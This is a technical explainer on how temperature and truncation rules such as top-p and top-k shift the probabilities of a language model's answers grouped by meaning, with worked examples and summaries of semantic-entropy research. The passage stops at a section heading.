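# How sampling temperature and decoding settings change the probabilities of a language model's answers, grouped by meaning

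## What a meaning-cluster probability is and where decoding settings enter

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT write their replies by drawing from those probabilities repeatedly, which is why the same question can get different replies. Researchers ask a model one question many times, group the replies by meaning, and treat each group's share of the replies as the model's confidence in that meaning. These shares can flag answers that the model probably made up. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, also tested whether disagreement among a small model's replies can tell a system when to pass a question to a larger one.

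The shares depend on the decoding settings as well as the model. These settings, also called the sampler, are the rules that turn next-token probabilities into words, and whoever runs the model chooses them. Changing them changes the shares, even when the model and the question stay the same. It is therefore unclear whether some particular setting recovers the model's own degree of belief, or whether the shares always depend partly on the sampler.

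### From next tokens to whole answers

A model's unit of text is the token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe it as a word-piece of often three or four characters, though very common sequences and important words such as numbers usually get a token to themselves. At each step the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever the answer already contains. These probabilities, with nothing rescaled or removed, are the raw distribution. The chain rule then gives a complete answer its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

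$$p(s \mid x)=\prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i},\,x)$$

Here x is the question, s the answer, s_i its i-th token and s_{<i} the tokens before that one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model asked for the capital of France gives probability 0.20 to "It" as the first token, then 0.50 to "'s", 0.90 to "Paris" and 0.80 to the token that ends the answer. The answer "It's Paris" then has probability 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.072. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so long answers have small probabilities even when the model puts nearly all its probability on one fact.

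Decoding settings change the next-token probabilities, which are the individual factors in an answer's probability, so they affect whole answers and meanings only indirectly. Temperature raises the next-token probabilities to a power and rescales them to sum to 1. Cut-offs such as top-p remove the less likely tokens before the draw. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), people who run language models mostly adjust temperature by hand until the text looks varied enough, and less often learn its value from questions with known answers.

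### Adding up the wordings

The chain rule gives the probability of one exact string, but people who ask a question rarely care about the exact wording of the answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings with the same answer. Since the probabilities of all strings sum to 1, each extra wording leaves less probability for the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, using "computer" and "PC" as their example, and argued that it makes the most probable string an unreliable guide to the right answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect in multiple-choice questions by subtracting the probability of each option's listed string from the total probability of all its synonyms, then adding up the differences. The paper also describes a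 prediction method that avoids the effect by picking the most likely class of equivalent strings.

A cluster probability carries that idea over to open-ended answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write it with a grouping function B, which takes a question x and an answer z and returns the number k of a meaning:

$$\Pr_{z\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[B_x(z)=k\right]=\sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k}p_\theta(z\mid x)$$

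The left side is the probability that an answer drawn from the model, whose parameters are θ, has meaning k. The right side adds up the probabilities of all the strings that B maps to k, each of which is a chain-rule product. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) wrote the same sum two years earlier in *Semantic Uncertainty*, using sets of sentences that share a meaning instead of B.

Nakkiran and colleagues allow B to be any function, and meaning enters the formula only through B. For the same model and question, grouping "Seattle" with "Seattle, WA" gives different cluster probabilities than keeping them separate. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) hold that there is no unique way to define a distribution over meanings, and they compare seven candidates.

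Take an invented example. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. At temperature 1 and with no cut-off, the model gives "Canberra" in six wordings, "Sydney" in one and "Melbourne" in one, with these probabilities:

| Meaning | Wordings | Probability of each wording | Cluster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

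The most probable string is "Sydney", which is more than four times as probable as any single wording of the right answer, but the most probable meaning is Canberra. The competition among wordings, measured as above against a list with one string for each city, is 0.54 − 0.09 = 0.45, and all of it is among the wordings of Canberra. On this question, a sampler that favours probable strings will therefore produce very different answer probabilities from one that draws from the raw distribution.

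The example specifies the probabilities of complete answers but not how each answer splits into tokens. Its three meanings account for all the probability, whereas a real model might also refuse or go off topic. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability outside the declared meanings "unexpressed mass". An analyst has to either give this mass its own cluster or drop it and rescale the rest. The paper also distinguishes grouped probabilities from the confidence figure a model generates as text when asked how sure it is. That figure need not match the cluster probability.

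### Sampling, grouping and counting

Nobody can compute the full sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens. Kuhn and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities from samples, and later work has largely kept their procedure.

Kuhn and colleagues' method begins by drawing answers, ten per question in their experiments, and temperature and cut-offs affect which answers are drawn. They state that the samples must come from p(s | x), the model's distribution over answers. They then tried several temperatures on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found that their uncertainty score best separated right answers from wrong ones at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. Choosing the temperature this way is sensible for detecting errors, but at 0.5 the answers come from a sharpened distribution, so the share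 of answers in each cluster estimates its probability under that distribution, not under p(s | x).

Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, so their samples also depart from the raw distribution. They report that the method is not particularly sensitive to such details, whereas Kuhn and colleagues found that the choice of temperature and sampling method can matter a good deal. Both findings are about how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It can still do this when the probabilities behind it change a lot, so neither finding shows what happens to the probabilities.

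The prompt also changes the raw distribution, although it is not part of the sampler. Farquhar and colleagues ask for one brief but complete sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples before each question and prompt for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. A model can spread one meaning over many more wordings when it has to answer in full sentences than when it has to answer in one word.

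The answers are then grouped by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other. The question has to be included as context, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that Paris is the capital of France. Kuhn and colleagues joined the question to each answer and passed pairs of these texts to a smaller model, which classified each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They required entailment in both directions. On 300 answers that they had labelled by hand, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Pishehvar and colleagues also extract a terse answer from each reply before comparing, and they count a pair as entailment when the classifier's probability for entailment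 exceeds 0.5.

To save work, the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster; Farquhar and colleagues use the first. This is harmless if sameness of meaning is transitive, but a classifier's judgments may not be, and then the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers arrived. The clusters can also be too fine. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The algorithm put them in separate clusters, so the method flagged a confabulation (their word for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary) even though the answers did not disagree.

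Then one counts. If ten draws in the Australian example bring five answers that mean Canberra, four that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne, the estimates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, against true values of 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06. The number of draws is a setting, and so is the choice between plain counts and estimates that weight each answer by its own probability. Published set-ups differ at every one of these points:

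| | Answers per question | Temperature and cut-offs | Grouping | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 10 | T = 0.5, after a comparison | Small entailment classifier | Summed answer probabilities |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | T = 1, top-p 0.9, top-k 50 | GPT-3.5 as judge of entailment | Weighted probabilities, or counts |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | 50 | T = 1 | A language model extracts short answers and compares them; string matching for mathematics | Counts |
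| Lamb and colleagues | 10 | T = 1, T = 0.5 or a fitted value | Small entailment classifier | Seven measures, counts among them |

Two laboratories could thus publish a "semantic confidence" for the same model on the same question and mean rather different quantities by it.

### Semantic entropy, calibration and credence

Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over meanings. For cluster probabilities p(c) it is −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as there are more meanings and their probabilities become more equal. In the Australian example it is 0.87 with natural logarithms, against 1.84 for the entropy over the eight separate strings, and the difference comes only from variation in wording. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found that ten answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when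 it was wrong. A wider spread therefore tends to accompany errors, but it doesn't show which meaning is true. Swapping the labels "Canberra" and "Sydney" in the example leaves the entropy at 0.87, and a model that gives the same false answer every time has an entropy of zero.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. Nakkiran and colleagues take the probability of the largest cluster as the model's confidence and check, over a set of questions, whether, for example, clusters with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. This differs from next-token calibration, which concerns the probabilities of single tokens and does not directly cover the meaning of a long answer. It also differs from discrimination, which is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A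 system that assigns 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the errors.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a field that studies how credences ought to change with the evidence. The philosopher Titelbaum points out that credences are also used in the theory of rational choice and in accounts of when evidence supports a hypothesis. Whether a language model has any credences is an open question. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it is at least plausible that models do, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the techniques researchers use to measure them may not measure them reliably.

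A credence, or degree of belief, about Australia's capital should change with evidence about Australia, not with an arbitrary setting such as temperature. Yet lowering the temperature changes the probability of the Canberra cluster, even though the model's parameters and the question stay the same. Someone who used that probability to price bets could buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the capital is Canberra for 54 cents under one setting, then sell it for less under another, and lose money whichever city is the capital.

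This argument depends on the choice of decoding settings being arbitrary. If there were a good reason to prefer one setting, the probabilities at the others would be distorted. Temperature 1 with no cut-off is the obvious candidate for a preferred setting, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Another is a temperature fitted to questions with known answers, though the fitted value also depends on which questions were used.

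## How temperature moves probability between meanings

Before a language model produces any probability, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature, written T, comes in just before the softmax, where the decoding software divides every logit by it:

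$$p_T(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}=\frac{p(v)^{\alpha}}{\sum_w p(w)^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{T}$$

Here z_v is the logit of token v and p(v) is its raw probability. The two forms agree because log p(v) differs from z_v by the same constant for every token, and that constant cancels in the division. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* points out that someone who can see the probabilities but not the logits can get the same result by raising the probabilities to the power α and rescaling them.

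### One choice at a time

Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 the exponent α is 2, so the decoder squares them to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides by their sum, 0.38, to get 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, and taking square roots instead of squares gives 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. The ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is the old ratio raised to the power α. The first token was originally 1.67 times as probable as the second, and this ratio becomes 2.78 at T = 0.5 and 1.29 at T = 2.

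Raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order, so the most probable token stays the most probable at every temperature. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* gives a short proof that the rate of change of entropy with α is −α times the variance of the logits under the tempered distribution. Variance cannot be negative, so entropy never rises as α rises, and therefore never falls as T rises. As T grows without limit, all tokens with non-zero probability approach the same probability. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top token, provided there is only one.

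A stronger result, which the paper traces to Marshall and Olkin in 1965, is that the distribution at a lower temperature majorises the one at a higher temperature. This means the top token has at least as much probability at the lower temperature, the top two together have at least as much, and so on down the list. Most reasonable measures of spread therefore rise with temperature, as entropy does. The paper also restates the known result that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

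These guarantees apply to a single distribution over a fixed list of options, and they can fail when distributions are averaged. For example, an analyst might ask the same yes-or-no question in two phrasings and pool the replies equally. If the probability of "yes" at T = 1 is 0.99 for one phrasing and 0.40 for the other, the pooled share is 0.695. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.9999 and 0.308, and the pooled share falls to 0.654. Lowering the temperature sharpens both distributions but moves their average closer to an even split.

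### Why the number of wordings matters

A meaning cluster is a sum over strings, so it can go wrong in a similar way. The simplest case to analyse is whole-answer temperature, which applies the exponent once, to the probability of the complete answer:

$$p_\alpha(s\mid x)=\frac{p(s\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

This treats all possible strings as the options in one very large choice, so everything in the previous subsection holds for strings. It does not hold for meanings. In the Australian example, the model gave Canberra six wordings of 0.09 each, Sydney one wording of 0.40 and Melbourne one of 0.06. Whole-answer temperature changes the cluster probabilities as follows:

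| | T near 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.125 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| Entropy over strings | 0 | 1.03 | 1.84 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Changing the temperature reorders the meanings but not the strings. "Sydney" is the most probable string in every column except the last, where all eight strings are equally probable. Canberra is the most probable meaning at T = 1, but it is only as probable as Sydney at about T = 0.83 and far less probable at T = 0.5. The entropy over strings rises with temperature, as the theorem requires, but the entropy over meanings rises and then falls. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 gives more varied sentences but lower semantic entropy.

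All of this happens because of the number of wordings. If Canberra had a single wording with probability 0.54, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would widen its lead, giving Canberra 0.64, Sydney 0.35 and Melbourne 0.01.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let a meaning have probability P, split evenly over n wordings, so that each has probability P/n. After the exponent, and before rescaling, the wordings together weigh

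$$n\left(\frac{P}{n}\right)^{\alpha}=n^{1-\alpha}P^{\alpha}$$

A meaning with one wording has weight P^α, and splitting it into n equally likely wordings multiplies that weight by n^(1−α). For n > 1, this factor is less than 1 when T < 1, equal to 1 at T = 1 (where α = 1), and greater than 1 when T > 1, so having many wordings lowers a meaning's weight at low temperatures and raises it at high ones. At T = 0.5 the factor is 1/n, so six wordings cut Canberra's weight from 0.2916 to 0.0486. At T = 2 the factor is the square root of n, or about 2.45 for six wordings.

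Rescaling divides every meaning by the same total, so for two meanings A and B the odds are

$$\frac{P_A^{(\alpha)}}{P_B^{(\alpha)}}=\left(\frac{P_A}{P_B}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

The number of wordings matters only where it differs between meanings. If every city had six equal wordings, the second factor would be 1 and whole-answer temperature would change the cities' probabilities as if each city were a single token. Setting the odds between Canberra and Sydney to 1 gives α = ln 6 / (ln 6 − ln 1.35) ≈ 1.20, so the two cities change places at T ≈ 0.83. As T falls towards zero, the comparison depends only on P/n, the probability of a single wording, so the leading meaning loses its lead at some temperature below 1 whenever its rival has the more probable single wording. The surface form competition of Holtzman and colleagues, described earlier, is this limit,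 where a method picks the most probable string.

The number of wordings depends partly on how the prompt asks for the answer. The next table keeps the three meanings at 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06 at T = 1 and changes only the number of equal wordings for Canberra:

| Wordings of Canberra | Canberra at T = 0.5 | Canberra at T = 1 | Canberra at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
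| 6 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

At T = 0.5, the probability of Canberra can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.64, depending on how many ways the model can write it. A meaning's probability at T = 1 therefore isn't enough to predict even whether changing the temperature will raise or lower that probability.

Real wordings are never equally probable, but the rule survives with an effective number in place of n. Write q for the distribution over wordings within one meaning, so that the q's sum to 1. The meaning's weight is then P^α times Σ q^α, and this last sum equals exp((1−α)H_α(q)), where

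$$H_\alpha(q)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i q_i^{\alpha}$$

is the Rényi entropy of order α, a family of spread measures that approaches the ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. For n equal wordings it is log n, which gives back the factor n^(1−α). For unequal wordings, exp(H_α) is the effective number. Suppose that Canberra had one main wording with probability 0.44 and five minor ones with 0.02 each. The effective number would be about 1.5 at T = 0.5 and about 3.5 at T = 2, because a low temperature nearly ignores the minor wordings and a high one gives them more say. Canberra would have 0.54 at T = 0.5, almost exactly its value at T = 1, and 0.61 at T = 2.

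High temperatures can also increase the unexpressed mass, the probability outside the declared meanings, which the eight-string example sets to zero. Suppose, again with invented figures, that off-topic strings have a total probability of 0.001, spread evenly over a million strings. They hardly matter at T = 1, but at T = 2 their combined weight is the square root of 0.001 times the square root of a million, or about 31.6, while the answers that name a city total about 2.7. More than nine in ten replies would be off topic. The probability of the declared meanings then depends mainly on how the analyst treats the off-topic strings.

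### Applying the exponent after grouping

The derivation assumes that the exponent acts on strings and that the analyst adds up the results. The analyst can reverse the order by adding up the wordings at T = 1 first and raising the cluster probabilities to the power α afterwards:

$$\tilde P_k=\frac{P_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j P_j^{\alpha}}$$

This formula does not contain n, so Canberra gets 0.64 at T = 0.5 and 0.46 at T = 2 whether the model has one wording for it or twenty. When tempering is applied after grouping, the number of wordings has no effect at any temperature. There is now a single choice between meanings, so the earlier guarantees apply. The most probable meaning stays the most probable, and the entropy over meanings rises with T.

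The wording argument therefore counts against applying any temperature other than 1 to strings, but it gives no reason to prefer 1 to 0.5 once the strings are grouped by meaning. Preferring T = 1 at that stage requires a different argument, and the later discussion of belief returns to this question.

This method no longer depends on wording, but it still depends on how finely the analyst divides the meanings. Suppose someone only wants to know whether the model answers "Sydney". With two groups, "Sydney" at 0.40 and everything else at 0.60, T = 0.5 gives the second group 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. With three groups, the same exponent gives Canberra 0.641 and Melbourne 0.008, a total of only 0.65, because the power of a sum is not the sum of the powers unless α = 1. Splitting a group into more categories lowers its total here, just as splitting a meaning into more wordings did before. An entailment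 classifier that puts "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate clusters would therefore change the tempered probability of the other answers too, even if the model had not changed. At T = 1, merging two clusters adds their probabilities and leaves the others unchanged.

### Token by token, or all at once

Deployed systems do not use whole-answer temperature. They apply the temperature to each next-token distribution in turn, rescale it, draw a token and move on. The probability of an answer under this token-level temperature is

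$$p'_\alpha(s\mid x)=\prod_i\frac{p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)^{\alpha}}{Z_\alpha(s_{<i})},\qquad Z_\alpha(s_{<i})=\sum_v p(v\mid s_{<i},x)^{\alpha}$$

In token-level temperature, the numerators multiply to p(s | x)^α, the same numerator as in whole-answer temperature. But whole-answer temperature divides every string by the same total, while token-level temperature divides by a product of local totals that depends on the string. For α above 1, a local total is 1 where the model is certain of the next token and less than 1 where it is not. Answers that pass through uncertain steps are therefore divided by a smaller number, so token-level sharpening gives them more probability than whole-answer sharpening does.

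Whether the wording penalty appears therefore depends on where the wordings first differ. Suppose that all six Canberra answers begin with the token "Canberra" and differ only after it, while "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have different first tokens. The first step then has three options, with probabilities 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06, which T = 0.5 changes to 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01. The later steps divide Canberra's 0.64 among its six endings without changing the total. If the six answers instead begin with six different tokens, and each of those tokens leads to only one answer, the first step has eight options and Canberra's total is 0.23, the same as under whole-answer temperature.

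Openings can also split the choice of city into two steps. Suppose Canberra and Melbourne answers share a first token with a total probability of 0.60, and Sydney answers start with a different one. The model picks an opening, then a city, then a wording. Its probabilities at T = 1 are the same as before, but the exponent now applies first to the openings, at 0.60 and 0.40, and then to the two cities that share an opening, at 0.90 and 0.10. The table compares these cases.

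| How the answers branch | Canberra at T = 0.5 | Canberra at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All six wordings share a first token | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Two first tokens, three wordings after each | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Six different first tokens | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Canberra and Melbourne share a first token, wordings differ after the city | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Whole-answer temperature, in all four cases | 0.23 | 0.67 |

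All of these give Canberra a probability of 0.54 at T = 1. Under token-level temperature, variation in wording after the city is settled doesn't affect that city's probability, but variation before then can lower it a lot. Short-phrase prompts probably keep the name near the start of the answer, and sentence prompts allow more variety before it. A cluster's probability at T = 0.5, the temperature Kuhn and colleagues settled on, therefore depends on how a model phrases its answers as well as how it divides probability between them.

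Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling draws from the distribution p^α over complete sequences, which they name the power distribution. Their proof compares the weight that each method gives to a candidate next token. Write p(v, c) for the probability of the token v followed by the completion c. Then

$$w_{\text{whole}}(v)=\sum_c p(v,c)^{\alpha},\qquad w_{\text{token}}(v)=\Big(\sum_c p(v,c)\Big)^{\alpha}$$

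To weight a first token, whole-answer temperature raises the probability of each string that starts with it to the power α and adds the results. Token-level temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to the power α. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token strings, where "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has 0. (These add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter here.) With α = 2, whole-answer temperature makes "a" the more likely first token, with a weight of 0.16 against 0.125 for "b", while token-level temperature makes "b" more likely, with a weight of 0.25 against 0.16 for "a".

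They also work out when such a reversal happens. Suppose one token has probability ε and leads to a single completion, while a rival token has a larger probability ε′ spread evenly over N completions. Token-level temperature gives the rival the higher probability, but whole-answer temperature gives it to the first token whenever ε is greater than ε′/N^(1−1/α). With Canberra as the rival, ε′ is 0.54 and N is 6, so at α = 2 the threshold is 0.54/√6, or about 0.22. Sydney's probability of 0.40 is well above this, so the reversal happens.

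Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, extend this to any two candidate tokens a and b. For each one, take the distribution over everything that could follow it, q_a or q_b. The odds of a against b under whole-answer temperature, divided by their odds under token-level temperature, equal

$$\exp\big((1-\alpha)\,[H_\alpha(q_a)-H_\alpha(q_b)]\big)$$

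If a is Canberra and b is Sydney, the endings that follow Canberra have Rényi entropy log 6 and those that follow Sydney have entropy zero, so the ratio at α = 2 is 1/6. This turns token-level odds of 1.82 into whole-answer odds of 0.30, in line with the table. In general, whole-answer sharpening takes probability away from tokens whose endings are more spread out.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a different paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, construct a model of two-token strings for any α above 1 on which token-level and whole-answer temperature almost never produce the same string. In an example of their construction, the first token is "a" with probability 1/11, followed by one certain completion, or "b" with probability 10/11, followed by any of 10,000 equally likely completions. At α = 2, token-level temperature starts with "b" 99% of the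 time, while whole-answer temperature starts with "a" 99% of the time. If "a" and "b" were two meanings, lowering the temperature from 1 would raise the probability of "b" from 0.91 to 0.99 at the token level but cut it to 0.01 at the whole-answer level. With a larger exponent, far fewer completions are enough. At α = 4, the value that Karan and Du found best for reasoning tasks, 22 completions produce an equally wide gap if "a" starts at 0.24 and "b" at 0.76.

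Karan and Du regard the preference for concentrated continuations as an advantage. On reasoning problems, they expect mistakes to be associated with early steps that look plausible but lead only to many unlikely continuations. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, give a related reason for sharpening: a correct answer can be more probable than any single wrong one but less probable than all the wrong ones combined. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30 and seventy different wrong answers have 0.01 each. At T = 1 the model is wrong 70% of the time. Whole-answer T = 0.5 squares these probabilities and renormalizes them, which gives the correct answer 0.09/0.097, or 93%.

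In the Australian example, the same arithmetic favours the wrong answer: the scattered strings all mean Canberra, and the concentrated one is wrong. Rényi entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it measures how the continuations spread, not whether they disagree. Sharpening favours the truth when errors scatter more than correct answers do. This may be common in mathematics, where a final number has few forms and there are many ways to make a mistake, but it needn't be common for factual questions in full sentences. Even in reasoning, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) report in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that whole-answer sharpening can put more probability on correct paths and still worsen results that combine several samples, because it suppresses paths of moderate probability that the combination relies on.

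### Drawing from the whole-answer distribution

Sampling from the whole-answer distribution is hard because its denominator is a sum over every possible string. Tomihari and Sato show that no rule based only on the current next-token probabilities can reproduce it in general, since the right weight for a token depends on all its continuations. Token-level temperature is still a reasonable starting point. Potraghloo and colleagues prove that, among methods that use only the text so far, sampling at token-level temperature 1/α minimises the variance of the correction each new token needs. The correction for a whole answer is the product of its local totals, the Z terms above. It lowers an answer's weight at each step where the model spread its probability over several tokens, and leaves the weight almost unchanged where one token had nearly all the probability. With six equally likely endings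 after "Canberra", the extra factor is 1/6, which converts the token-level result to the whole-answer one. In practice, Potraghloo and colleagues generate several candidate answers in parallel, discard those with low weights and duplicate those with high weights.

Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts with text from the model, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then compares the old and new versions by their values of p^α, adjusted for how likely the model was to produce each rewrite, and the result determines whether it keeps the new version. The comparison needs only a ratio of two probabilities, so the denominator, which is impossible to compute, cancels. After enough rounds, the draws approach the power distribution. With their settings, the method generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on 500 competition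 mathematics problems.

After a finite number of rounds, the sampler may still be near its starting point. Zhou and colleagues observe that cutting the text at a random place mostly rewrites local details and seldom revisits the early decision that set the approach, so they cut where the model's next-token entropy has just jumped. Anyone estimating cluster probabilities with such a sampler would face the same difficulty, because many rewrites change a sentence's wording but not its meaning.

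Models can also be trained to approximate temperature scaling over whole sequences. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call token-level temperature myopic because it sharpens the next token without regard to what follows. They fine-tuned models over a range of temperatures so that one model could generate approximately from the tempered distribution over whole sequences at the temperature a user requested. They tested this on image, character and language models, and report a 10% improvement in accuracy on a multiple-choice analogy task. Because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, a cluster probability from such a model depends on the training as well as on the sampler.

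### Lower temperature, more varied strings

Raising T always increases at least the entropy over strings when temperature is applied to whole answers, but not necessarily when it is applied to each token. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* gives a counterexample using a toy model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.01 after a 0 and 0.51 after a 1, so it is nearly certain in the first case and close to a coin toss in the second.

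Lowering the temperature sharpens each choice, which reduces the entropy. It also makes a first token of 1 more likely, because 0.51 is greater than 0.49, and after a 1 the next choice is still close to even. At moderate exponents, this second effect can outweigh the sharpening, so the entropy rises. The next choice after a 0 is nearly certain and has almost no entropy left to lose, and the choice after a 1 loses entropy slowly because its two options are nearly equal. The paper's main explanation gives 0 as the more likely first token, but with these parameters it is 1.

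The entropy of the first token plus the expected entropy of the second gives the total, in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

| Exponent α | Temperature | First token is 1 (token-level) | Entropy (token-level) | Entropy (whole-answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.510 | 1.074 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.520 | 1.053 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.530 | 1.058 | 0.689 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.599 | 1.077 | 0.024 |
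| 30 | 0.033 | 0.769 | 0.957 | below 0.001 |

As token-level temperature is lowered from T = 1, the entropy falls, rises to slightly above its starting value, and then falls again. At T = 0.1, this model's strings are very slightly more varied than at T = 1, although most users would expect that setting to make the output almost deterministic. Under whole-answer temperature, the entropy only falls.

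As temperature falls, the two methods also favour different strings. Whole-answer temperature concentrates probability on 00, the most probable string, whose original probability is 0.485. Token-level temperature moves probability towards 11, which starts at only 0.260, because it sharpens the choice of first token towards 1 without accounting for the second token. If the first token decided the meaning of the answer, the probability of the meaning "1" would go from 0.51 to 0.53 at α = 3 under token-level temperature, and to 0.23 under whole-answer temperature.

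The rise in this example is small, and the parameters were chosen to produce it. The paper leaves open whether anything similar happens in real language models, but notes that its result fits experiments by Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), who found only a very weak correlation between temperature and the creativity of a model's text. The conditions for the effect could plausibly arise in question answering, if a slightly more probable opening led into an open-ended explanation and a slightly less probable one led into a fixed phrase. Lowering the temperature would then produce more of the explanations. The effect on semantic entropy would depend on whether those explanations differed in meaning or only in wording.

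## What top-p, top-k, greedy decoding and other search rules remove

Temperature changes how probable each next token is but leaves every token possible. Most systems also apply a cut-off, which removes the less likely tokens. Some systems search for a probable answer instead of drawing tokens at random. Both methods can give some meanings a probability of zero.

### The rules step by step

In their tutorial, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, apply cut-offs to probabilities that temperature has already rescaled. To produce one token, the software then goes through four steps:

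1. Apply the temperature to get the next-token probabilities.
2. Sort the tokens from most to least probable and decide which ones to keep.
3. Set every other token's probability to zero and divide the kept probabilities by their sum.
4. Draw one token, add it to the text and start again.

The cut-offs differ only in step 2. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) defines the common ones. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts p between 0.9 and 0.95. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. At min-p 0.1, for example, if the top token has probability 0.8, the minimum is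 0.08. As *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) explains, this makes min-p stricter when the model is more confident. Some systems combine cut-offs. For example, an algorithm in *Asymptotic Semantic Collapse in Hierarchical Optimization* (2026) applies top-k and then top-p.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling one. Beam search keeps several partial answers. At each step, it extends each one with every possible next token, multiplies the partial answer's probability by the token's, and keeps the M most probable results, where M is the beam width. When the answers are complete, it returns the most probable one it found.

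The argument for cut-offs comes from open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, argues that a model's probabilities for unlikely tokens are unreliable, and that beam search produces bland or repetitive text. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token it keeps has non-zero probability in the true distribution, which the model approximates. The guarantee doesn't cover the deleted tokens, some of which may be good.

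### Cut-offs in the Australian example

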